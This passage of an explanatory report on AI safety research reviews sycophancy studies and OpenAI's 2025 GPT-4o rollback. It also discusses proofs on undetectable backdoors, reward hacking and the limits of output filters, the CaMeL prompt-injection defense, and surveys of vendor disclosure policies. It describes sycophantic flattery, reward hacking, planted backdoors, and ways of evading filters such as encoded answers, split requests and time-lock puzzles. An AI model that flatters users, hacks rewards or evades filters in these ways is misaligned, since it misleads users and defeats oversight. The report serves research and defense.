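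Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, estimated how much agreement influences such choices. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic and had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted this formula to the raters' choices:

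P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight raters gave that feature, and σ converts the total into a probability. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

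Even six points can matter, because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can amplify raters' preferences. If raters prefer the agreeable answer 56 times out of 100, a chatbot that imitated them would agree with users 56% of the time. Training it to maximize reward instead pushes it toward agreeing almost every time, unless something else in the score outweighs that preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this effect mathematically.

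Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They gave it replies to users who believed one of 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions, so users who do might favor agreement more strongly.

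Sycophancy also has causes other than approval training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families at different stages of training. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every model did so after post-training. A developer who stopped using approval ratings would therefore probably still see some sycophancy.

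### Early demonstrations and a cheap remedy

In December 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published a large set of tests that language models had helped to write. In the sycophancy tests, run on models with up to 52 billion parameters, a fictional user described their background and views, then asked a multiple-choice question about a subject such as politics or philosophy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that larger models more often gave the answer the user preferred. Training on human feedback did not reduce the behavior.

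Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found the same pattern in Google's PaLM models. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the model with 8 billion weights to the one with 62 billion, and by another 10.0% in the model with 540 billion. They also tested questions with clear answers, such as whether 1 + 1 = 956446. When the question was neutral, all but the smallest model rejected nearly every false sum. But if the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too.

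To remedy this, Wei and colleagues briefly trained models further on artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no connection with the right answer. In one example, a fictional professor denies that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment, and the model has to say that it does. They removed any claim a model could not judge without the user's opinion, because training on those would only have taught it to guess.

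The extra training reduced agreement on the opinion questions by 4.7% to 10.0%, and the larger models became almost perfect on the false sums. The smallest model got worse and accepted every false sum. The training took six hours on 512 chips for the largest model, a small expense for a company like Google. But much of the behavior remained, and Wei and colleagues tested the fix only on multiple-choice questions similar in form to the training examples.

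Wei and colleagues mentioned that ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard were not very sycophantic in preliminary tests. Two months later, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta by giving them more natural tasks. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more highly if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user hinted at a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. If a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, even though they could name the right poet when asked directly. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user doubted its answer.

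### The GPT-4o update

Most of what outsiders know about the April 2025 incident comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

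The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the clicks this way before, despite collecting them for years.

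The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, including those of the model's behavior. The company had also tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. None measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

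OpenAI gave the users' positive response more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial with users was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it measured approval, which the new reward had trained the model to seek.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

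OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with a model's behavior or personality could block a release, even when the measurements looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first. It also said it would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

### Four days or more than two years

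OpenAI deployed a first mitigation two days after it finished releasing the faulty update and had fully withdrawn the update after about four days. It could act this quickly because it still had the previous version, controlled every copy of the product, and did not have to work out how to make a model less sycophantic.

Perez and colleagues' tests had shown sycophancy in language models about 28 months before the 2025 update. ChatGPT came out only weeks before those tests, so OpenAI had little warning before the first release but plenty before the update. The rollback restored a version that was less sycophantic but still sycophantic, so whether the broader problem was fixed depends on whether later models improved on that version.

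### Whether newer models are less sycophantic

The clearest improvement is in ChatGPT. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, which replaced it as ChatGPT's main model in August 2025. A language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT and graded the replies. In 20-turn conversations, GPT-5 showed about a third as much sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice as GPT-4o, but it was still sycophantic and rarely contradicted the user.

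Kirgis and colleagues also ran the conversations through the API, the interface programmers use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. When they tested the same model through the API two months apart, the results reversed. Most studies use the API because it is easier to automate, so their figures may not describe what ordinary users see.

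Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made the broadest comparison. They chose 30 decisions that economists often study, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. For each decision, they wrote one message from a user leaning one way and one from a user leaning the other. They sent all 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, and another model counted each reply's arguments for and against the user's leaning.

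All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. The estimated change was a fall of 0.24 percentage points a year, with an uncertainty range from a fall of nearly two points to a rise of more than one. Conlon and Schwardmann gave every model the same system prompt, designed to imitate a consumer chatbot, so the study may have missed improvements that companies made through their own prompts.

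A one-sided reply does not necessarily lead to a worse decision. In the main experiment, about 1,500 people made ten of the decisions each, some after talking to a chatbot and some without. Although 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments favored the user's leaning, the chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers to factual problems more accurate. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that it would push people further apart. However, the conversations lasted a few minutes and concerned fairly impersonal choices, so the result may not hold for someone who spends weeks discussing a delusion with a chatbot.

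*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) compared eight versions of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts, using a model to score the replies from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5. The average was 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. Two-thirds of these replies came from models given an added instruction to resist false claims. Without such an instruction, the averages were 1.90, 2.64 and 2.01.

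Sycophancy therefore rose in one generation and fell in the next, without dropping below its starting level. The generations included different mixes of large and small models, but the mid-sized Flash models alone show the same pattern, scoring 1.43, 1.71 and 1.53. Grading is the weakest part of the study. The main judge was one of the Gemini models being tested, and the five people who checked its scores included Keough and three family members. An outside model, DeepSeek V3, scored the replies as less sycophantic on average, so the absolute scores are less certain than the rise and fall.

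### Accuracy and warmth

In Keough's study, a short instruction to put truth above agreement cut the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16. It worked better than a longer instruction that told the model to reason through several steps before answering. The effect was strong even for the prompts that drew the most flattery, in which users demanded praise for their intelligence or abilities.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, measured the drawbacks of such an instruction. They tested eight current models in conversations where a simulated user repeated a request, cited personal experience or pushed back. In one, a user anxious about a performance review wants help justifying manipulated test data. They scored each conversation once for sycophancy and once for whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings and circumstances. A model could therefore refuse to justify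 the data and still fail on the second score by ignoring the user's anxiety.

With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26.2% to 64.4% of the conversations designed to provoke it. Nearly all these failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them. An instruction to prioritize accuracy greatly reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but it also made them colder. The researchers then wrote an instruction asking for both accuracy and warmth and tried it on four models, two of which appear in the table.

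| Instruction | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |

The combined instruction removed more than half of the sycophancy from both models without making them colder. The researchers wrote it with their own scoring rules in mind, so it might do less well on another test. They also made the conversations deliberately hard. Each scenario had two versions, and if a DeepSeek model had failed either, they kept one it had failed. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often users encounter sycophancy in practice.

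The results show that developers could reduce sycophancy without retraining. OpenAI took the same kind of approach when it changed ChatGPT's system prompt that Sunday night. A lasting fix through training is harder. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, no method for this has been established yet, and even carefully filtered training data can produce a sycophantic model.

### How the definition changes the result

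Developers report more progress than most of these studies do. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic called sycophancy "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. The usual doubts about system cards apply, but this claim and the 102-model comparison could both be accurate, because the two tests measured different things.

| Test | What counts as sycophancy | Result |
|---|---|---|
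| Anthropic | Unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas | Sonnet 5 much better than Sonnet 4.6 |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More arguments for the user's leaning than against it | Present in all 102 models, no trend since 2024 |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Giving in to pressure, weighing evidence unfairly, or undeserved praise or blame | 26.2% to 64.4% of hard conversations |

If a user is leaning toward leaving a job to open a café, an older model might call the plan brilliant, then give three reasons for it and one against. A newer model might give the same four reasons without the compliment. The newer model would probably do better on Anthropic's measure, even though 75% of its arguments would still support the plan. Anthropic was also comparing a model with its predecessor, and a much improved model can still favor the user's side.

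A model's ranking can reverse depending on how a benchmark defines sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes two benchmarks run on the same models. Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly measures agreement with a user's factual claims, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures how far a model protects the user's self-image. One part of ELEPHANT uses posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a model fails if it says a person the forum blamed was not at fault.

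Some definitions of sycophancy also cover good behavior. Pulipaka and colleagues complain that SycEval counts every changed answer as sycophancy, even when the user's objection was right, and that ELEPHANT can count deserved sympathy as a failure. A developer that trained a model to do well on such a measure might make it stubborn or unfriendly.

In its system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, and suggested that this might be linked to the reduction in sycophancy. People who tried the model before release also found it less warm than Sonnet 4.6 in personal conversations.

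Flattery and encouragement of delusions therefore count as reduced in ChatGPT, and probably in Claude. The reduction in ChatGPT came with GPT-5, about 32 months after the first demonstration. Arguing mostly for the user's side still counts as open, because nobody has shown that a deployed mitigation made it rarer.

### Pressure from users and governments

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment provides some evidence against the idea, suggested by the 2025 incident, that competition for users should make chatbots steadily more flattering. People rated a chatbot made more sycophantic as slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and they were no more eager to use it again. The experiment did not test a chatbot that was less sycophantic than usual. Companies may already have settled near the level that users like best, which would explain why sycophancy has neither risen nor fallen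 much since 2024.

A company that reduces sycophancy may still face complaints. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a warmer companion, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. The protests do not prove that people wanted to hear falsehoods. The experiments with instructions suggest that a model can be warm without giving in to users, but users who are attached to one model may not care about the distinction.

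State governments, by contrast, are putting pressure on AI companies. In December 2025, a group of attorneys general asked the companies to test models for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release and to keep safety decisions separate from efforts to raise revenue, according to California Insider's *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. Eleven days later, a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed the company, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026).

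On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)).

Florida's complaint likewise describes sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. OpenAI's own account supports a weaker charge. The company said the 2025 flattery was an unintended result of several changes, but admitted that it had rewarded the model for users' approval and released it despite testers' doubts.

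OpenAI answered the October suits by pointing to its protections for young users, parental controls and reminders to take a break. These may prevent some of the worst harm, but they do not make the model less likely to agree with an adult. The suits concern suicide, violence and delusions, so they give developers much more reason to change how chatbots handle those conversations than to correct milder sycophancy, such as giving a hopeful café owner three reasons to go ahead and one to wait.

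## Proofs about which failures can be removed completely

A mathematical proof can cover all defenses of a given kind, including ones nobody has invented yet, while experiments can show failure only for defenses already tried. But a proof holds only under its assumptions, which real products often do not meet.

### Accuracy against robustness

Image classifiers that resist adversarial examples tend to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that no training method can avoid this for one kind of data. Each input in their data has a label, +1 or −1, and a set of numbers that give clues to the label. One strong clue matches the label with probability p, say 95%. Each of the many weak clues is a random number that averages η when the label is +1 and −η when it is −1. With 10,000 weak clues and η = 0.03,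 a single weak clue is almost useless, but the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

The attacker may shift each clue by up to 2η, here 0.06. This hardly affects the strong clue, but it is enough to make the weak clues look exactly as they would for the opposite label. If a classifier is wrong on a share e of ordinary inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most

e × p / (1 − p)

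With p = 0.95 and e = 0.01, the ceiling is 19%. Out of 10,000 inputs, the strong clue is misleading in 500. A classifier that makes at most 100 mistakes must get at least 400 of those 500 right, so it has to follow the weak clues at least 80% of the time when the clues conflict. The attacker reverses the weak clues in the other 9,500 inputs. These look just like the conflicting cases, so the classifier again follows the weak clues at least 80% of the time and gets at most 1,900 right. In the original 500, the attacker can make every clue point to the wrong label. The best possible total is therefore 1,900 out of 10,000.

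A classifier that is wrong 4% of the time without an attack can be at most 76% accurate under attack, and one that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a standard type of linear classifier, ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% in both cases.

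The ceiling depends on the data, because a classifier could be both accurate and robust by relying on the strong clue alone if that clue were always right. The ceiling also applies only if the attacker is allowed changes large enough to make one class look like the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that pairs of pictures from different classes that are this close are too rare to appear in the test sets of standard image collections, and concludes that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic" to image classification. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects to the attack itself. When the strong clue is already misleading and the attacker reverses the weak ones, all the evidence favors the other label, so choosing that label is arguably not a mistake. Robust image classifiers may therefore lose accuracy today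 because of training methods that can still be improved.

### Certified robustness

Some classifiers can provide a certificate, a proof that no change below a stated size can alter their answer for a particular picture. For ordinary networks, checking this exactly is NP-complete, which in practice makes it too slow for large ones. Designers can instead build a network whose scores never change by more than L times the size of the change in the picture. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the guaranteed radius for such a network:

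(top score − second score) / (L × √2)

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.3, no change smaller than about 0.49 can affect the answer. Anyone with the network can calculate this limit from a single run.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks of this kind with up to two billion weights. On CIFAR-10, their best network classified 92.7% of pictures correctly, and 81.7% were both correct and certified safe from changes up to a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. On ImageNet, the figures were 57.0% and 41.2%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was 22.4%. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of radius 36/255 shifts each value by less than one brightness level out of 255, whereas attackers on the RobustBench leaderboard may shift every value by eight.

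A certificate guarantees only that a classifier's answer will stay the same when the input changes slightly. Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier that is confidently wrong about a picture will also be confidently wrong about very similar pictures.

Randomized smoothing can certify almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability and requires far more computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a version nearly ten times faster.

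Chatbots rely on attention, an operation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, and there is no fixed limit on how much a small change in its input can alter its output. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network with certificates comparable to those for image classifiers. Such a certificate would still do little against jailbreaks, because it would cover only small changes and an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt.

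### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

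Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a check to the finished model that reverses the model's decision if the altered digits contain a valid signature for the rest of the application. To find even one such application by testing, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Seeing a few backdoored applications would not help the bank create another.

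An expert with access to the model's code might notice the signature check, but the second construction withstands full inspection. The company uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. The bank could distinguish these from genuine random numbers only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers consider too hard for any efficient program. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of network, not for large language models.

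The bank can still protect itself without detecting the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers used in training and require a mathematical proof that the company trained the model correctly, although this is expensive and works poorly if the bank is also paying for the company's expertise. It could also add noise to each application to disrupt the trigger, but it would need to know how large the trigger might be. Further training is less reliable because the company can design a signature backdoor that survives it.

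These constructions require control over the training process or the weights. An attacker who can only poison data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors that enter training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training on a set of labeled examples can teach the model to recognize the trigger, a defender with equally many labeled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognize it too. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked well for the attacker.

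Defenders seldom have a collection of trigger examples, so this result does not give them a detector. But it does mean that cryptography is not the reason current detectors miss backdoors planted by this kind of poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof covers a different part of the problem, which is that a customer may be unable to rule out a backdoor in a model from an untrusted supplier, however much they test it.

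### Rewards that cannot be hacked

Reward hacking is possible because developers train a model on a stand-in for what they want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a stand-in unhackable if no change in behavior can raise it while lowering the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic, which is worth 1 to the owner, than by cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because a choice that earns the robot more is then never worth less to the owner.

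This changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else earns 0.5 and is worth 0.5. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 40% of the time earns 0.4 but is worth 1.4. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system can vary its probabilities freely, a stand-in is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviors exactly as the true reward does or treats them all as equal. This is because the expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system does each thing, and if two such sums rank behaviors differently, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds among behaviors that score close to the maximum. If the list of possible behaviors is finite, however, there is always a useful stand-in that is imperfect but unhackable.

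The definition is strict, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily lead to hacking, because the model may never find the harmful behavior during training. The theorem also allows for a perfect check, which is realistic for arithmetic but rarely for a large program. It explains why adding a few more tests seldom guarantees honest code, but not why some companies' models cheat far more often than others'.

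*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker standard, under which a system trained on the stand-in reward is hacking only if it earns less true reward than a chosen baseline. For a self-driving car, the baseline could be typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that rewards corrected by its method meet this standard. A system could still cheat sometimes, as long as its overall true reward was no lower than the baseline's.

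### Filters outside the model

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gave several reasons why a filter cannot reliably judge text by its meaning. One is Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property. A filter therefore cannot correctly classify all code as harmful or harmless. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, but malware detection shows how hard the task is in practice.

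Their second argument does apply to answers of limited length. A user can ask the model to encode its answer with a secret rule. Any harmless-looking text could then be a harmful answer in code, so a filter that receives only the output, without the rule, would have to block everything or nothing. The argument assumes that the model can apply the rule accurately. A classifier that receives the whole conversation, as Anthropic's newer one does, has a better chance of detecting the harmful answer, because the user may have stated the rule there.

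An attacker can also split up a harmful task. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A user could request each of the program's functions in a separate conversation, where it would look harmless, and then assemble them. The testers who got an exploit with Fable 5.1's help did something similar.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long, fixed amount of work to solve. In the classic version, the solver must calculate

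r^(2^t) mod n

This means squaring r t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, ten squarings give 16. The puzzle's creator knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can use this to replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with 4, which gives 2⁴ = 16 immediately. In a real puzzle, n is far too large for anyone else to factor, and cryptographers know of no other shortcut.

In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle. The locked message looks like random digits, which the attacker uses to choose the words of an ordinary-sounding prompt. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. The filter does not have enough time to solve the puzzle and cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for output filters, including those with more computing power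 than the model, when the harm in an answer is itself very hard to recognize.

They admit that the model in the proof is contrived, since an ordinary chatbot does not search its prompts for hidden puzzles. Languages and codes that only the main model can interpret are a more realistic version of the weakness. The theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not rule out monitors that examine internal activity. These proofs also do not explain why some companies' safeguards take experts far longer to break than others', since the same theoretical limits apply to all of them.

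### When approval training increases sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an exact condition for when approval training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. In an idealized version of the training, each possible answer's probability changes according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is how strongly training pushes toward high rewards. Agreement becomes more common if e^(β × reward) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for correcting ones.

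Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time, and each agreeing answer earns a reward of 1.0 while each correction earns 0.5. Training raises the agreement rate to 64% with β = 2 and to 83% with β = 4. If corrections earned more than agreeing answers, the same training would make agreement rarer.

In the paper, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. They suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asks a question also rates the answers, though they have not tested this. The thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI added to ChatGPT's training in 2025 came from users rating answers to their own questions.

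They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep approval training from increasing sycophancy. In the worked case it is 0.5, which lowers the reward for agreeing to match the reward for correcting and keeps the rate at 40%. But the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also does not remove the agreement that base models already show.

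### Useful protection without a perfect filter

Security engineers regularly work on problems they cannot solve completely. No antivirus program can correctly judge every possible program, but companies still use antivirus software, limit what each employee can access, and monitor accounts for suspicious activity. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating language models the same way. Cryptographers have similarly proposed reducing spam without having to recognize it, by making each sender's computer solve a small puzzle for every message. This takes little computation for an ordinary user but a lot for someone sending millions of messages.

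For prompt injection, the most promising designs limit what a deceived model can do. In the best known, Debenedetti and colleagues' CaMeL, one model plans the work from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), earlier two-model designs protected the plan but not the data that passed through it. CaMeL labels every value with its source and who may read it, and ordinary program code checks these labels before each action.

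Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a confidential report to the address in a colleague's email, and an attacker has put a different address in that email. The second model may extract the wrong address. Even then, the program will not send the report to the attacker, because the label on the report lists who may read it.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, while completing about as many tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). The protection depends on the quality of the rules about who may read what, which someone has to write. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL writes its plans in a form of Python, whose flexibility makes it difficult to prove in advance where data can go. It recommends a programming language designed for security instead. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the approach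 to several agents that work together.

### Open failures without an impossibility proof

None of these theorems shows that a language model can never learn to separate its user's instructions from the text it reads. The results on filters explain why a detector for malicious text must miss some attacks, but not why so many products let a stranger's message influence their actions.

There is also no such proof for chatbots' tendency to argue mostly for the user's side. The theorem on approval training is about agreement with false beliefs, and it includes a remedy. A question such as whether to open a café has no correct answer to reward, so a developer would first have to decide how balanced a reply should be.

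Go has no hidden information and is finite as long as the rules forbid endless repetition, so a strategy that no opponent can exploit must exist. KataGo still loses to ring attacks because nobody has found a training method that gets close enough to that strategy.

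## Surveys of practitioners, disclosure policies and published research

Several research teams have examined many organizations, papers or incidents to count how many organizations have defenses or respond when an AI system fails. Calculating a repair rate would require listing failures and later testing whether each one was fixed. None of these teams ran such tests, so their counts can provide only part of the data needed.

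### Practitioners' accounts of their defenses

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organizations for Microsoft in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*. They spoke to the developer in charge of machine learning models and the person responsible for security at each one. Only three of the 25 organizations that gave a usable answer said they secured their machine learning systems. The other 22 lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. (The paper's introduction puts this figure at 25 of 28, nearly the same percentage.) All 28 considered AI security important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One analyst worried most about targeted phishing emails and malware, and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

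Many security analysts wrongly assumed that popular machine learning libraries already resisted such attacks. At the time, researchers were still breaking nearly every published defense. The sample left out startups and consisted mostly of organizations in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government, so the average company was probably even less prepared.

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed 139 practitioners and counted how many of seven protective measures each organization had. Most of the measures were general, such as documentation or an incident response plan. Organizations had more of them if someone had already got around their AI systems, if they expected an attack within a year, or if they had used machine learning in production for longer. Company size made no significant difference.

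A single questionnaire cannot show whether companies adopted defenses before or after an attack. Companies that monitor their models closely will also notice more attacks, so they may report more of them even if their defenses came first.

In the survey, 24 people (17.3%) said someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described something that fits the definition of a machine learning attack. Two of these were image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. In another, staff hired to label training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

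Many respondents dismissed particular attacks because they thought outsiders could not reach their data or models. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests they may have been right, since companies gave outsiders little access. If so, some of the missing defenses were unnecessary. This reasoning does not apply to an email agent, which has to read messages from strangers.

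*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on existing language models, mainly by writing prompts and connecting the models to other software. The interviews covered how they evaluate their products, not whether they defend them, so they cannot show whether the 2020 figure of three in 25 has improved. Developers like these, who have to wait for a supplier to repair the model, matter more now.

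### Which flaws vendors agree to hear about

A disclosure policy tells outsiders where to report a security flaw and which flaws the vendor will consider. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the policies of 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that supply models, about half mentioned AI flaws and 8% had no channel.

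The table shows how vendors treated five kinds of failure when they mentioned them. Model extraction means copying a model by sending it many queries.

| Failure | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

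These percentages are based on very small numbers. The 71% for prompt injection is ten acceptances out of 14 mentions, and ten vendors would be less than 4% of the whole sample. For hallucination, the paper's introduction gives 17%, but its counts come to 14%. Most of the other vendors had written nothing about these failures, rather than excluding them.

Vendors were much more consistent when they described a flaw by its consequences. They accepted 91% of the flaws they defined as a breach of a security goal, such as reading another customer's data. Vendors may therefore decline to fix a reported jailbreak but fix the same kind of trick when a researcher shows that it leaks private data. OpenAI responded similarly to Rehberger's 2024 reports about ChatGPT's memory.

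Some vendors excluded failures because they did not think they could fix them. Google wrote that fully mitigating jailbreaks might be "completely infeasible" and that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behavior "cannot be fixed directly". The difficulty of fixing jailbreaks is a reasonable objection to paying for every one, because researchers could produce them endlessly, but it is a weaker reason to refuse reports of them, since developers use successful attacks to train the next model.

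A vendor's disclosure policy is also a poor guide to what it repairs. Cursor's policy did not mention AI, yet the company fixed prompt injection flaws in its coding tool. OpenAI sent reports about model behavior to a separate channel without rewards, but still trained its models to resist jailbreaks. The study can therefore help estimate how many vendors invite reports, but not how many reports lead to a repair.

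### How far policies lagged behind research

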